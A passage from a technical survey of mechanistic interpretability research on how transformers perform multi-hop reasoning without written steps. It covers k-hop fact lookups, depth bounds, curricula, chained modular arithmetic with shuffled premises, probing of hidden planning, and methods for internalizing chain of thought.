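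The number of possible questions is a stronger reason to expect exponential growth. With 20 relations, each person in the bottom tier starts 20ᵏ different chains of k hops. To test whether the number of possible questions matters more than the number of facts in a chain, Yao and colleagues limited how many relations could appear in each of the first two hops of a four-hop question. With only one relation in each, the base budget was enough. The required budget rose rapidly as they allowed more relations.

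How often each fact appears supports the same conclusion. With 20,000 questions, each fact appears in its position about ten times on average, whether the questions have two hops or four, so a lack of training on individual facts can't explain why the longer chains fail.

However, limiting the relations also effectively shortens the chain. If the first two relations are always "instructor" and "teacher", each of the 100 starting people always leads to the same person two tiers up. The model could store these 100 links directly and skip a lookup, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the number of combinations from the number of steps. On the larger dataset, the share of possible questions that the model needs also halves with each added hop, so the data requirement seems to grow more slowly than the number of combinations.

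When Yao and colleagues trained the medium and large versions of GPT-2 from scratch on the smaller dataset, both needed the same budgets as the small version. On the larger dataset, a small GPT-2 already trained on ordinary text also needed the ×10 budget for three hops and the ×100 budget for four.

In *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025) give some theoretical support for exponential growth. They study a task in which the model alternates between k lookups given in the input and k hidden ones that it has to learn. They prove that a broad class of learning methods, often used as a stand-in for gradient descent, needs either data or computation exponential in k if it trains only on full-length examples. But in their task the model has to infer the hidden lookups from final answers alone, while Yao and colleagues' model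 also sees every fact in the profiles. So the proof makes exponential growth plausible for Yao and colleagues' task but doesn't establish it.

### Four lookups at one position

In "Barack, wife, born", the starting entity comes first, so the model can do one lookup at "wife" and the other at "born". Yao and colleagues' questions put the starting entity last, as in "Who is the advisor of the mentor of the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" No position before "Jennifer" can contain anything about her instructor, so the model has to do all four lookups at her name or the few tokens after it.

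Linear probes show that the model uses the last of these tokens, the space after "Answer:". Only from this position can the probes consistently recover all four people along the chain (three bridge entities and the answer). Finding the bridge entities there is better evidence of intermediate reasoning than finding Michelle at "wife". The model would represent Michelle at "wife" anyway because it was trained on the atomic fact, but in the four-hop training data it never has to name Jennifer's instructor at the end of a question.

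To test whether the model uses these people to find the answer, Yao and colleagues patch the vector at the last token with one from another question. The two questions differ in only one person along the chain. For example, they might share the first bridge entity, have different second ones, and arrive at the same third one. If the model works step by step, the swap should change the answer only while the model is using the second bridge entity, and not after it has found the third.

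The results match this prediction. Changing the first bridge entity has the strongest effect in layer 1 and little effect in higher layers. Changing the second matters mainly in layers 2 and 3, and changing the third and fourth people matters in later layers still. So the same position represents each person in turn as the computation moves up the layers.

Information about each relation stays at that relation's position until the model uses it. For instance, patching the token for the fourth relation still affects the answer as late as layer 4, which suggests that the information has not reached the last token before then. In another test, Yao and colleagues patched only the outputs of the feed-forward blocks, and the relation tokens mattered only in layer 1. Deeper layers therefore seem not to process the relations further at those positions.

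### Whether depth has to grow with the chain

If each lookup takes at least one layer, a shallow model should fail on long chains. Yao and colleagues trained models with two to five layers on the smaller dataset, using budgets large enough for the 12-layer model.

| Hops | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| 3 | 13% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
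| 4 | 25% | 38% | 83% | 95% |

A model needs one more layer than there are hops to exceed 90% accuracy. Yao and colleagues call these experiments preliminary, and removing layers also removes weights that could store facts. Depth is not the only influence, since the two-layer model does better on four hops than on three, perhaps because the four-hop training set has four times as many questions.

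They also prove a lower bound on depth. For a transformer with L layers, H attention heads per layer, vectors of d numbers and p bits per number, they show that some sets of relations require

$$L \ge \frac{k}{8pdH}.$$

In the proof, two imaginary people share the work of running the transformer. Alice has the relations and Bob has the name of the starting entity.

1. The relations come first in the question, so Alice can compute every vector before the name without any help from Bob.
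2. Bob computes the vectors at the name and the tokens after it, which the proof counts as four positions. For these he needs Alice's contribution to the output of every head in every layer.
3. If the attention weights do not depend on the starting entity, Alice can compute her contributions without knowing the name. Each is a vector of d numbers, so she sends Bob at most 4LpdH bits.
4. Bob can now find the answer for *any* starting entity. Two chains of relations that lead to different answers must therefore produce different messages, so there can be at most $2^{4LpdH}$ such chains.
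5. Yao and colleagues construct two relations that can form at least $(3/2)^k$ chains with different effects. One moves entities around a circle, and the other sends one particular entity to a dead end and leaves the rest alone. It follows that 4LpdH is at least $k\log_2(3/2)$, which is more than k/2, and rearranging gives the bound.

The bound places no practical limit on Yao and colleagues' model. With d = 768, H = 12 and 16-bit numbers, the denominator is 8 × 16 × 768 × 12, or about 1.18 million. The bound would require a second layer only for chains of more than 1.18 million hops, and would rule out a 12-layer model only for chains of more than 14 million. The proof also requires at least k + 2 entities, and the larger dataset has only 500.

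The bound is so loose because Alice can send almost 590,000 bits per layer in the proof, while four relations from a list of 20 take only about 17 bits to specify. The theorem is relevant to very long chains in a network of fixed size, but the evidence that four hops take more layers than two comes only from the experiments.

The proof also relies on the assumption in step 3. Yao and colleagues consider it reasonable because they see no obvious way for attention that depends on the starting entity to help. This seems right for the circuit they found, since the last token has to read the next relation whichever entity the chain starts from. But a lower bound has to hold for every possible circuit. In a different circuit, the earlier positions could each hold part of a table of answers for the whole chain of relations, and the last token could attend to the part that covers Jennifer. They leave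 open whether the proof needs the assumption.

They point out that a standard conjecture in complexity theory also implies that depth must grow with k for some sets of relations, even with only five entities. That argument doesn't need the assumption about attention, but it gives no precise rate of growth. *AgentVidBench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-step questions about videos, uses Yao and colleagues' theorem to argue that a transformer of fixed depth can't answer questions in one pass once the number of hops is large enough. This argument keeps the assumption about attention.

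A network can also make up for a lack of depth with width. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) describes ways to answer k-hop queries without chain of thought. Either the embeddings grow with $R^k$, where R is the number of relations, or the width of the feed-forward block is proportional to the number of entities times R.

### Learning shorter chains first

Yao and colleagues found that models need much less data if they learn shorter chains first, an approach called curriculum learning. For the four-hop task, the model trains on two-hop questions, then on two-hop and three-hop questions together, and finally on all three kinds. On the larger dataset, it reaches 100% accuracy with 100,000 four-hop questions (×5), compared with 2 million without the curriculum. A three-hop model reaches 96.3% with 40,000 three-hop questions, compared with the 200,000 it needed without the curriculum.

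However, the shorter questions are also training data. The four-hop curriculum includes 32,000 two-hop and 100,000 three-hop questions as well as the four-hop questions, for a total of 232,000. That is about a ninth of the original requirement, while the four-hop questions alone are a twentieth. With the curriculum, the amount of training data required still grows with k. Yao and colleagues excluded test questions that contained a shorter training question, so that the model could not answer part of a test question from memory.

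Training on the same questions all at once works much less well. With 100,000 four-hop questions, the mixed model scores 3.7%, although it trains for as many steps in total. Mixing helps more on the smaller dataset, where 40,000 four-hop questions give 99.8% accuracy with the shorter questions mixed in and 9.2% without them. Besides ordering the questions, the curriculum gives the model more than twice as much practice on two-hop questions, because it spends the first 10,000 of its 40,000 steps almost entirely on them.

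Wang, Nichani and colleagues prove that, for their own task, adding easier examples removes the exponential data requirement, whether the model trains on them first or together with the harder ones. Yao and colleagues' mixed model shows no such improvement on four hops in the larger dataset. This does not contradict the proof, which covers a different task and shows only that the data requirement grows polynomially with k, so the requirement can still be large.

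Activation patching at successive checkpoints suggests why the curriculum helps. When the model trains only on four-hop questions, all three bridge entities begin to affect its answers at about the same time, around step 17,000. With the curriculum, the first bridge entity begins to affect its answers in the first stage, the second in the next and the third in the last. Yao and colleagues conclude that the model builds each new part of the circuit on the existing parts.

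This makes sense, because a four-hop question rewards only the right final answer, and finding Jennifer's instructor does little to improve that answer until the other three lookups also work. Two-hop questions reward the first lookup much sooner. But the order in which the parts appear is weaker evidence than it might seem. A two-hop question has only one bridge entity, so Yao and colleagues could look for a second one only after three-hop questions were added.

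### Several steps in one layer

In Yao and colleagues' task, the model has to recall the facts from its weights. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) had already found, in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, that transformers can take several steps in parallel when the facts are in the prompt instead. They gave a six-layer model the shuffled edges of a random 16-node tree, along with the root and one leaf. The model had to output the path from the root to that leaf, and it got the whole path right for 99.7% of new trees.

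The model predicts the next node by working backward from the leaf. Layer 1 copies the start of each edge to the position of its end, so that one position represents the whole edge. Each later layer can find the edge that leads to the current node and move up to the node where that edge starts. The model moves one step per layer, up to five steps. Every layer can read the same edges from the prompt, so the model doesn't need a separate copy of each fact in each layer's weights.

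Brinkmann and colleagues tested this by replacing a layer's attention output with the output for a different tree where the climb had reached the same node. For paths of up to five edges, this hardly changed the model's performance, which is strong evidence that the output represents that node and nothing else that affects the answer.

For longer paths, the model also climbs the tree from other nodes. It stores the resulting partial paths at positions it doesn't otherwise need, such as commas, and joins them to the main path in the last layers. Patching these positions has no effect on paths of up to four edges, a very small effect at five and a significant one beyond that. The model also has a cruder method for long paths, favouring children of the current node that have children of their own. The circuit analysis covers only prompts that list the edges from the leaves upward, although the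 model was trained on shuffled lists.

If every position takes part, the number of hops can double with each layer. Suppose that after one layer, every position stores the destination of one hop. In the second layer, each position can attend to that destination and copy the one stored there, which gives two hops. A third layer gives four hops, and a fourth gives eight.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, studied chains of lookups in sequences of letters. In "b a e b c a b e b d e a", one hop goes from the final "a" to the previous "a" and returns the letter after it, "b". A second hop goes from that "b" to the one before it and returns "c". They proved that $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers are enough for k hops. In their experiments, models with four, five and six layers did well on up to 4, 8 and 16 hops respectively, matching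 the formula. The models' attention patterns also closely matched the intermediate results in the proof.

This method needs four layers for four hops, while Yao and colleagues' models needed five to exceed 90% accuracy. Their depth experiments therefore can't establish whether the number of layers needed grows linearly with chain length. The patching results are better evidence that the models work through the chain one step at a time, because they show each bridge entity in turn.

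Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, found a similar method in models that search a network of one-way connections for a path to a goal. Each position stores the set of points that its own point can reach, and each layer merges some of these sets. The method accounted for almost all the examples they examined in the trained models and did not appear in an untrained one. But the models often merged smaller sets than they could have, and a model trained to look up to 12 steps ahead could look 13 or 14 steps ahead but no further. Training succeeded less often as the networks being searched grew, and larger models didn't solve the problem.

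A later theoretical paper, *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026), shows that a transformer with m layers and suitable weights can look $1 + 2^{m-3}$ steps ahead when m is at least 3, which gives nine steps for six layers. Its proof that training finds such weights covers only two-layer models that write out their search.

Writing out intermediate steps can also remove the need for more than one layer. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies Brinkmann and colleagues' tree task with one-layer transformers that use chain of thought. For the letter task, Sanford and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer must write at least k tokens unless it is very large. A looped transformer gets extra steps by repeating its layers, as in the experiments by Kohli and colleagues.

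### Parallel steps with facts in the weights

Doubling is harder in Yao and colleagues' task because the prompt contains only one person, Jennifer, and the other positions contain relations. The model would have to combine the relations before applying them to her. For example, it would need to work out who "the teacher of the instructor" is for each of the 100 people in the bottom tier.

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) prove in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that this is possible in general. They study automata, simple machines that move from one state to another with each input symbol. A k-hop question fits this description, with people as the states and relations as the symbols. Their construction combines neighbouring symbols in pairs, then combines the pairs, and so on, so the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the sequence length. Some automata need only a fixed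 number of layers at any length. For example, a single layer can find whether a light is on after a series of switch presses by counting the presses and checking whether the total is even or odd.

This does not conflict with Yao and colleagues' lower bound. Liu and colleagues' construction uses vectors whose length grows with the number of states. Yao and colleagues assume that k is smaller than the number of entities, so if d is at least that number, k/(8pdH) is less than 1 and the bound allows any depth.

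Still, combining relations would be harder for a model that answers Jennifer's question than following one person from hop to hop. If it stored the result of every pair of relations, it would need 40,000 results for the first two hops and another 40,000 for the last two, compared with 8,000 single facts. It could instead represent a whole table of 100 destinations in one vector and combine such tables, but that is much more complicated than following one person. With 12 layers for four hops, the model doesn't need to do either.

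Liu and colleagues call any exact solution a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than the sequence length. Such a solution can be a valid computation that gives the right answer for every input of a given length, rather than a procedure that works only on the training pattern. But the shallow solutions their transformers learned often failed outside the training distribution, including on sequences of new lengths. Liu and colleagues could avoid this by training the models to write out each state and to favour recent tokens, so that the models followed the sequence one step at a time.

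## Chained modular arithmetic with ordered and shuffled premises

Chained arithmetic avoids one of the main difficulties of two-hop queries, which is storing thousands of separate facts in the right layers. Addition and subtraction modulo 23 have only 2 × 23 × 23 = 1,058 cases, and every step of every chain is one of them. Lin and colleagues use such chains to study whether the order in which a problem states its steps changes how a model solves it.

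### Steps in order of calculation

The model is a 12-layer GPT-2 with rotary position embeddings, which encode the distance between tokens and help it handle inputs longer than those in training. The first line of each problem adds or subtracts two numbers, and each later line combines the previous result with a new number, as in "a = 4 + 6, d = a + 5, c = 1 + d". Plus and minus are equally likely, and the variable is equally likely to come before or after the operator. The model has to give the answer immediately, without first writing the values of a or d.

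The training data includes every one-step problem and 25,000 templates for each length from two to five steps. A template fixes the numbers and operators but not the letters, and each one appears with two sets of letters, for a total of about 202,000 problems. With only one set of letters per template, the model did poorly even on templates from its training data when the letters changed. The test set excludes any problem whose first two calculations match those of a training problem.

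The model solves 100% of new problems with up to five steps. It solves 99% of six-step problems and nearly 90% of seven-step problems, although it never saw chains that long in training.

The result for six steps is a little surprising in a transformer with separate weights in each layer, because no training problem required a sixth step. Lin and colleagues don't explain which layers perform it. If each step takes at least one layer, the model can perform at most about 12 steps, and the drop between six and seven steps suggests that the limit may be lower.

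### Following a result through the layers

To find out how the model reaches its answers, Lin and colleagues patch in states from a run with a different first number. Replacing a single vector has little effect, perhaps because several routes carry the same information, so the team replaces blocks of vectors spanning two neighbouring layers and two neighbouring tokens.

The largest effects lie along a diagonal. In the lower layers, the answer depends on the states at the end of the first line. In somewhat higher layers, it depends on the states at the end of the second line, then the third, and so on. Changing the first operator instead of the first number gives a similar diagonal. This suggests that the model computes each result at the end of its line, then uses it in the following layers to compute the next one.

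Changing the first number also changes every later result, so the diagonal alone doesn't show what information is passed along it. Lin and colleagues therefore compare alterations that change d with ones that keep it at 15. The patches still affect the answer in later lines when d changes, but their effect fades between the second and third lines when d stays the same. So the later lines seem to depend on the first two only through the value of d.

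This is strong evidence for a staged layer circuit. A model that added up all the numbers at the end would not need d, so patching the end of the third line would have little effect whether or not d had changed.

Lin and colleagues also patch the attention and feed-forward blocks of each layer separately. Attention matters most in the middle layers, and the feed-forward blocks in the early and final ones. The researchers suggest that the early feed-forward blocks prepare the numbers and operators, attention passes results from line to line, and the final blocks strengthen the correct answer. They do not identify which weights do the addition.

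Another test limits how far back each token can attend. Each line takes six tokens, such as "d", "=", "a", "+", "5" and the comma. With a window of six, a token can attend only to itself and the five before it, so the comma ending one line can't attend to the comma ending the previous line. The model then completely loses its ability to solve five-step problems. Once the window extends to the previous line's result, accuracy recovers rapidly.

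The recovery is more informative than the collapse, because removing connections a model used in training could break it for many reasons. A model that gathered all the numbers at the final token should still fail with such a short window, but one that passes each line's result to the next only needs to attend to the previous line.

### The same problems in shuffled order

Lin and colleagues then train a model on the same kind of problem but vary the order of the lines, or premises. Each template appears in up to five orders, which gives about 850,000 problems. They test the model with premises in the order of calculation, in reverse and at random.

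The model still solves every two-step problem but does much worse on longer ones. With premises in the order of calculation, accuracy falls to 0.43 at five steps and 0.23 at six. The other orders give similar results, for example 0.38 and 0.19 when the premises are reversed.

Most errors occur when a line subtracts a variable from a number, as in "b = 3 − a". The table shows accuracy by the number of such lines, again with premises in the order of calculation. Guessing would score about 0.04.

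| Steps | All problems | No subtracted variable | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.35 | | |
| 4 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.12 | |
| 5 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

On five-step problems, accuracy falls from 0.92 to 0.20 when a single variable is subtracted. The overall scores don't show this difference. A quarter of the lines after the first subtract a variable, so about 32% of five-step problems have no subtracted variable, and those problems account for roughly three quarters of the model's correct answers. At six steps, 24% of problems have no subtracted variable, which is close to the overall accuracy of 0.23.

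Lin and colleagues' explanation is that the model chains the numbers together without working out the variables. Take this problem:

$$a = 6 + 2,\qquad b = a - 3,\qquad c = 4 + b.$$

Solving step by step gives a = 8, b = 5 and c = 9. Adding and subtracting the numbers directly, as 6 + 2 − 3 + 4, also gives 9, whatever the order of the lines. If the second line is instead b = 3 − a, then b is −5, or 18 modulo 23, and c is 22. A model that still subtracts the 3 and adds the other numbers gets 9.

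This would explain why the order of the premises matters so little. The ordered model's results, by contrast, vary only slightly with the number of subtracted variables, even on seven-step problems.

### Why subtracted variables require the order

The difference between the two cases becomes clear if we write each line after the first as $x_k = s_k x_{k-1} + t_k$. Here $t_k$ is the new number with its sign, and $s_k$ is −1 if the line subtracts the variable and +1 otherwise. If $t_1$ is the result of the first line, the answer after K steps is

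$$x_K = \sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big(\prod_{j=i+1}^{K} s_j\Big)\,t_i.$$

Without subtracted variables, every product is 1 and the answer is a plain sum. Each subtracted variable reverses the sign of everything calculated before it, so the model has to identify which lines come earlier in the calculation. These are the lines to the left in an ordered problem, but in a shuffled one the model can find them only by matching variable names.

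Each token can attend only to earlier tokens, which makes this harder. Suppose the problem reads "c = 4 + b, b = 3 − a, a = 6 + 2". The model can't compute b at the end of the second equation, because a is defined only in the third. The ordered model's method of computing each result at the end of its equation therefore doesn't work.

The model could instead start at the question and work backward, keeping track of the sign and the running total. Brinkmann and colleagues' model climbed a tree from leaf to root in much the same way, one edge per layer. Lin and colleagues' model should have enough depth for this, since it has 12 layers and its training problems have at most five steps. A 24-layer version trained from scratch did no better, which also suggests that a lack of layers isn't the main problem.

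### How much the chaining shortcut explains

The model can subtract a variable correctly but has difficulty doing so in a longer chain. It solves essentially all two-step problems, a quarter of which have the form "b = 3 − a", and 83% of three-step problems with one subtracted variable. If it only chained numbers, its accuracy on problems with a subtracted variable would be about 1 in 23, because the chained answer would be right only by coincidence. Its accuracy is that low only on five-step problems with two or more subtracted variables.

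Because the models trained from scratch were so inaccurate, Lin and colleagues applied patching to a larger GPT-2 that started from pretrained weights, using three-step problems. When the second line added a number to the variable or subtracted a number from it, only the states at the numbers and the final output affected the answer. When the second line subtracted the variable from a number, the state at the variable also affected the answer. These results fit direct chaining in the easy cases, but they also indicate that the model uses the variable's value when chaining would fail.

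Premise order also affects the larger model in a way that simple chaining doesn't predict. On five-step problems with three subtracted variables, the model scores 0.97 with premises in the order of calculation and 0.06 with them in reverse. It may have learned something like the ordered model's circuit alongside the shortcut, though Lin and colleagues did not patch it on problems of this length.

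The amount of training data may also matter. Only about 0.4% of five-step problems, or roughly 100 of the original 25,000 templates, have four subtracted variables. When Lin and colleagues trained the larger model on 50,000 templates per length, accuracy on these problems with premises in the order of calculation rose from 0.05 to 0.25. With 500,000 five-step templates, it reached 0.47. They conclude that more data doesn't remove the underlying flaw, since the model still fails on about half of these problems and gains little on longer chains.

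The improvement suggests that rarity contributes to the very low scores at the right of the table. But chaining is a much better explanation for the drop from 0.92 to 0.20 in the model trained from scratch. Rarity can't explain that drop, because five-step problems with one subtracted variable are more common (42%) than those with none (32%).

Lin and colleagues found a similar weakness in commercial and open language models, which suggests that it isn't specific to small models trained on this task.

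### Whether the ordered model also uses a shortcut

Lin and colleagues argue that even the ordered model relies on a shortcut. In its training data, the variable in each line always refers to the result of the line before, so the model can carry that result forward without checking the variable's name. In their view, true reasoning would instead track the variables first and then calculate.

They infer this from the training data and don't test it directly. A problem such as "a = 4 + 6, d = a + 5, c = 1 + a" could test it, because the last step uses a rather than d. The correct answer is 11, but a model that ignored the variable names would add 1 to d and give 16. This failure is likely because the attention-window results show that the model can solve ordinary problems while attending only a short distance back.

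Even if the ordered model did fail, calling its method a shortcut would be misleading. The patching tests clearly show that it computes the intermediate results and uses them, whereas chaining numbers skips them. The model probably lacks a way to find the right result when that result isn't in the previous line. It therefore has a staged layer circuit that works only for a narrow problem format.

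### Shuffled problems with written solutions

A model can learn to track variables through shuffled premises if it also learns to write out its solutions. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on artificial school maths problems. They are a different group from the one that tested the four two-hop splits. Lin and colleagues later adopted their arithmetic modulo 23 and their version of GPT-2 with rotary position embeddings.

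A typical sentence in these problems gives the number of backpacks in each film studio as the sum of two other quantities. A quantity can depend on up to four others, so the calculations form a branching network instead of a single chain. The sentences come in random order, and many of the quantities are irrelevant to the question. The model writes a solution that defines one quantity at a time and splits the arithmetic into single operations. The training solutions include only the necessary steps.

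The conference version, published under the same title (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2025), reports accuracy by number of operations. A 12-layer model trained on solutions of up to 21 operations solved 99.4% of new problems with exactly 21 operations, 94.4% of those with 28 and 82.8% of those with 32. An answer counted as correct only if the whole solution was valid, and no test problem shared a solution template with the training data.

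The model writes out the arithmetic, so it doesn't need to hold a long chain of values internally, but it still has to select the steps internally. Given X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X and Y = X + 2, with a question about Y, the shortest solution computes X and Y but leaves out E. The model almost never includes an unnecessary step, even in solutions longer than those in training, so it must work out which quantities the answer depends on.

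### What the probes found before the first step

Ye and colleagues used probes to find out when this information becomes available. At the end of the question, before the model had written anything, a probe could predict whether a quantity was necessary with 99.6% accuracy for 21-operation problems and 95.5% for 32-operation problems. Another probe was about 99% accurate at predicting whether one quantity depended on another, even before the question appeared and even for quantities irrelevant to it. During the solution, other probes could predict the value of each quantity and whether the model had enough information to compute it next.

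The method changes the model's input, unlike an ordinary linear probe. The experimenters cut the problem text off at the point of interest and append the name of the quantity they want to probe, since each problem mentions many. They keep the model frozen and train a linear classifier on the last layer's vector at the end of the name, along with a small adjustment to the input embeddings. The same procedure gives much lower accuracy on a randomly initialized transformer, so most of the accuracy must come from the model's trained weights.

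However, the appended name passes through every layer and can attend to the whole problem at each one, so the model might work out whether the quantity is necessary only after the name is appended. The high accuracy therefore shows that the model can determine this without writing any steps, but not that it had already computed a complete list of the necessary quantities.

The model's mistakes are better evidence that it uses what the probes detect. Ye and colleagues replaced the questions in some problems with new ones, which led the model to write more unnecessary steps than usual. In one such test, the probe for necessity correctly classified 93.4% of all quantities, but only 31.6% of the unnecessary ones that the model included in its solution. It had wrongly classified most of these as necessary before the solution began. This is still a correlation, because Ye and colleagues did not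 change the model's internal states to see whether the solution would change too.

Davis (2024), in *An Ill-Designed Study of Math Word Problems in Large Language Models*, argues that the study's problems are nonsensical and far more uniform than real word problems, and that arithmetic modulo 23 removes any connection to the real world. The harder test problems differ from the training problems only in length, so he considers success on them unimpressive. He also argues that a network trained only on such text isn't a language model.

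These are good reasons not to treat the results as evidence about ordinary maths problems. They matter less for whether a transformer can trace dependencies internally. Davis writes that he wouldn't have objected at such length to a paper presented as a study of abstract arithmetic constraints.

Davis also says the probe results for necessary quantities add nothing, because a model that writes the shortest solution must have worked out the entire solution in advance. This is overstated, since to write the first line the model needs to find only one quantity that is both necessary and ready to compute, and it can leave the rest until later. His objection to Ye and colleagues' claim that the model learns dependencies it has no use for in training is stronger. When the question comes last, any of the dependencies might matter, so working them out beforehand would help the model.

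These results suggest that a 12-layer transformer of this type can learn to track variables. The training signal may explain the difference from Lin and colleagues' results. A written solution shows the model which quantity to compute at each step, whereas their shuffled model learns only from the final answer. But the two datasets differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

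### How depth affects the hidden planning

Ye and colleagues also trained models with different numbers of layers. They split the models into two groups and adjusted the widths to keep parameter counts similar within each group. Models in one group had about twice as many parameters as those in the other. The table gives the average accuracy across all their test sets.

| Layers | Smaller models | Larger models |
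|---|---|---|
| 4 | 72.2% | 68.6% |
| 8 | 90.3% | 91.3% |
| 12 | 91.9% | 92.1% |
| 16 | 92.5% | 95.0% |
| 20 | 94.0% | 94.7% |

Extra width doesn't make up for having only four layers. On the hardest problems, with 32 operations and the question at the end, the larger four-layer model scored 27.3%, while a 20-layer model with about half as many parameters scored 87.4%. Most of the improvement comes between four and eight layers.

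Probes at different layers suggest why depth helps. In a 20-layer model, probes on lower layers can identify necessary quantities close to the question, such as those that directly determine the answer. Probes can identify quantities several dependencies away only in higher layers. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model works backward from the question layer by layer. This resembles a staged circuit for planning, in which each stage finds the quantities that the previous ones depend on, but the evidence comes only from probes.

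They add that a plan of t steps may not need t layers, because one layer might handle several steps, perhaps less accurately. Training the model to write out its backward search would also reduce the need for depth. Davis thinks that, with these qualifications, the finding matters little for real language models. The qualifications rule out any simple formula for the required depth, but the four-layer models' poor results still show that depth matters for this task.

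Extra layers allow more sequential steps, but they only help if the model learns to use them. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) compares models with 8, 16 and 32 layers that answer logic problems directly. The models were trained on problems with a logical depth of up to six and tested on problems with a depth of up to 12. Without an added "corrective" training objective, the deeper models did no better than the eight-layer one.

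### Shortcuts when a model learns one task after another

A shortcut can also affect what a model learns next. Redman, Johnson and Robinson (2026), in *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning*, trained models from scratch on a series of related tasks. They compared BERT, a transformer with separate weights in each layer, with ALBERT, a looped version of it. In both models, unlike in GPT-2, every token can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, so the models can use a definition wherever it appears.

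The tasks use the symmetries of a triangle, the rotations and flips that leave its outline unchanged. Each line of a problem applies another symmetry to the previous result, and the lines are shuffled. Lin and colleagues' arithmetic has the same structure, but for a polygon with 23 sides. Adding a number corresponds to a rotation, and subtracting the variable from a number corresponds to a flip. The order of rotations doesn't affect the result, but swapping a flip and a rotation usually does.

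Each of the three tasks uses one flip and the symmetry that does nothing, so a result has only two possible values. The models train on four-line chains, one task at a time for 100 passes each, without returning to earlier tasks. Redman and colleagues test them on chains of up to six lines.

Both models learned the first task perfectly at the trained length. ALBERT also handled longer chains, while BERT scored about 50% on them, no better than guessing. ALBERT then learned the second and third tasks faster than the first. BERT's speedup was smaller, and in one of four runs it couldn't learn the new tasks.

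Redman and colleagues looked for the cause in the attention patterns of smaller versions with six layers and one attention head per layer. In ALBERT, each line attends mainly to the line before it in the calculation, as expected if the model repeats the same step along the chain. In BERT's later layers, attention concentrates on a single token in the first line, which they interpret as a shortcut. They acknowledge that attention patterns don't prove that ALBERT repeats the same step.

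The number of layers each model needs fits the paper's interpretation. ALBERT needed at least four layers to solve four-line chains. BERT could solve them with two if it had enough attention heads, and a two-layer model is unlikely to work through four lines one at a time.

Both models forgot the earlier tasks almost completely as they learned new ones. Mixing in just 1% of the old training examples largely prevented this but didn't teach the models to combine what they had learned. Redman and colleagues also trained the models on tasks that shared an element, then tested them on chains that moved between those tasks. On the fifth line of these chains, ALBERT scored about 35% without old examples and nearly 60% with them, compared with 85% when trained on the combined task from the start.

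Training on chains that gradually joined the tasks brought ALBERT close to that 85%. With the same training, BERT stayed below the level it reached when trained on the combined task from the start. Redman and colleagues conclude that the shortcut BERT learned at the beginning had become entrenched.

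## Models trained to drop their written steps

The school-maths models of Ye, Xu and colleagues learned to track variables from written solutions, but they still had to write out their steps to reach an answer. Other models first learn to write the steps, and further training then removes them until the model gives the answer immediately. This ability is called an internalized chain of thought. Models trained this way can solve problems that the same networks fail to learn from questions and answers alone, but that doesn't mean they still perform the removed steps internally.

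### Copying a teacher's internal states

*Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (Deng, Prasad and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea of training models to drop their written steps. It used three networks, all fine-tuned from pretrained GPT-2 models. A teacher writes out its steps, an emulator learns to predict the teacher's internal states, and a student uses the predicted states to answer.

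While the teacher writes, its states form a grid with one row per layer and one column per written token. The method uses roughly the diagonal of this grid, from layer 1 at the first token to the top layer near the last one. Training then has three stages:

1. The student learns to answer with the teacher's diagonal states in place of its own, one per layer, just after the question.
2. The emulator learns to predict those states from the question alone, also one per layer.
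3. The two networks are joined, and training continues on the final answers only.

The diagonal matters because each state reflects slightly more of the written steps than the one below it. The diagonal states gave 100% validation accuracy on products of two four-digit numbers, compared with 29.9% for the states of every layer at the first written token.

GPT-2 Small, with 12 layers, solved 97% of four-digit test problems this way but only 10% of five-digit ones. GPT-2 Medium, with 24 layers, solved 96% of both. Deng and colleagues suggested that the smaller model might have too few layers for the calculation. This is unlikely, because GPT-2 Small solved 95% of five-digit problems when trained with their later method.

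The final stage of training also changes what the emulator predicts. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the emulator predicts both the teacher's state and the token the teacher would write at each point. Before the final stage, the predicted tokens resemble the teacher's steps, but afterwards they make no sense to a reader. GPT-2 Medium's accuracy rises from 9.4% to 21.9% over the same stage. So the method, which was designed to copy written steps into successive layers, works better when the model is free to depart from them.

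### Removing the steps stage by stage

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, needed only one network. They fine-tuned a pretrained model to write its steps, then shortened the steps as fine-tuning continued.

For 12 × 34, the steps are the two partial products, 48 + 360. All numbers appear with their digits reversed, which makes the steps easier to predict. The model therefore reads "2 1 × 4 3", writes "8 4 + 0 6 3" and answers "8 0 4". Training proceeds as follows:

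1. Train the model to write all the steps and then the answer.
2. Delete the first token of the steps, here the 8, and train the model to write the rest.
3. Continue deleting tokens from the left until the model has to answer straight after the question.

If $x$ is the question, $z_1, \dots, z_m$ are the tokens of the steps and $y$ is the answer, the loss at training step $t$ is

$$-\log P_\theta\big(y,\; z_{1+\min(s(t),\,m)}, \dots, z_m \mid x\big), \qquad s(t) = \left\lfloor \Delta\,\frac{t}{T} \right\rfloor,$$

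where $T$ is the number of training steps in one pass through the data and $\Delta$ is the number of tokens deleted per pass. In the main experiments, $\Delta$ is 8.

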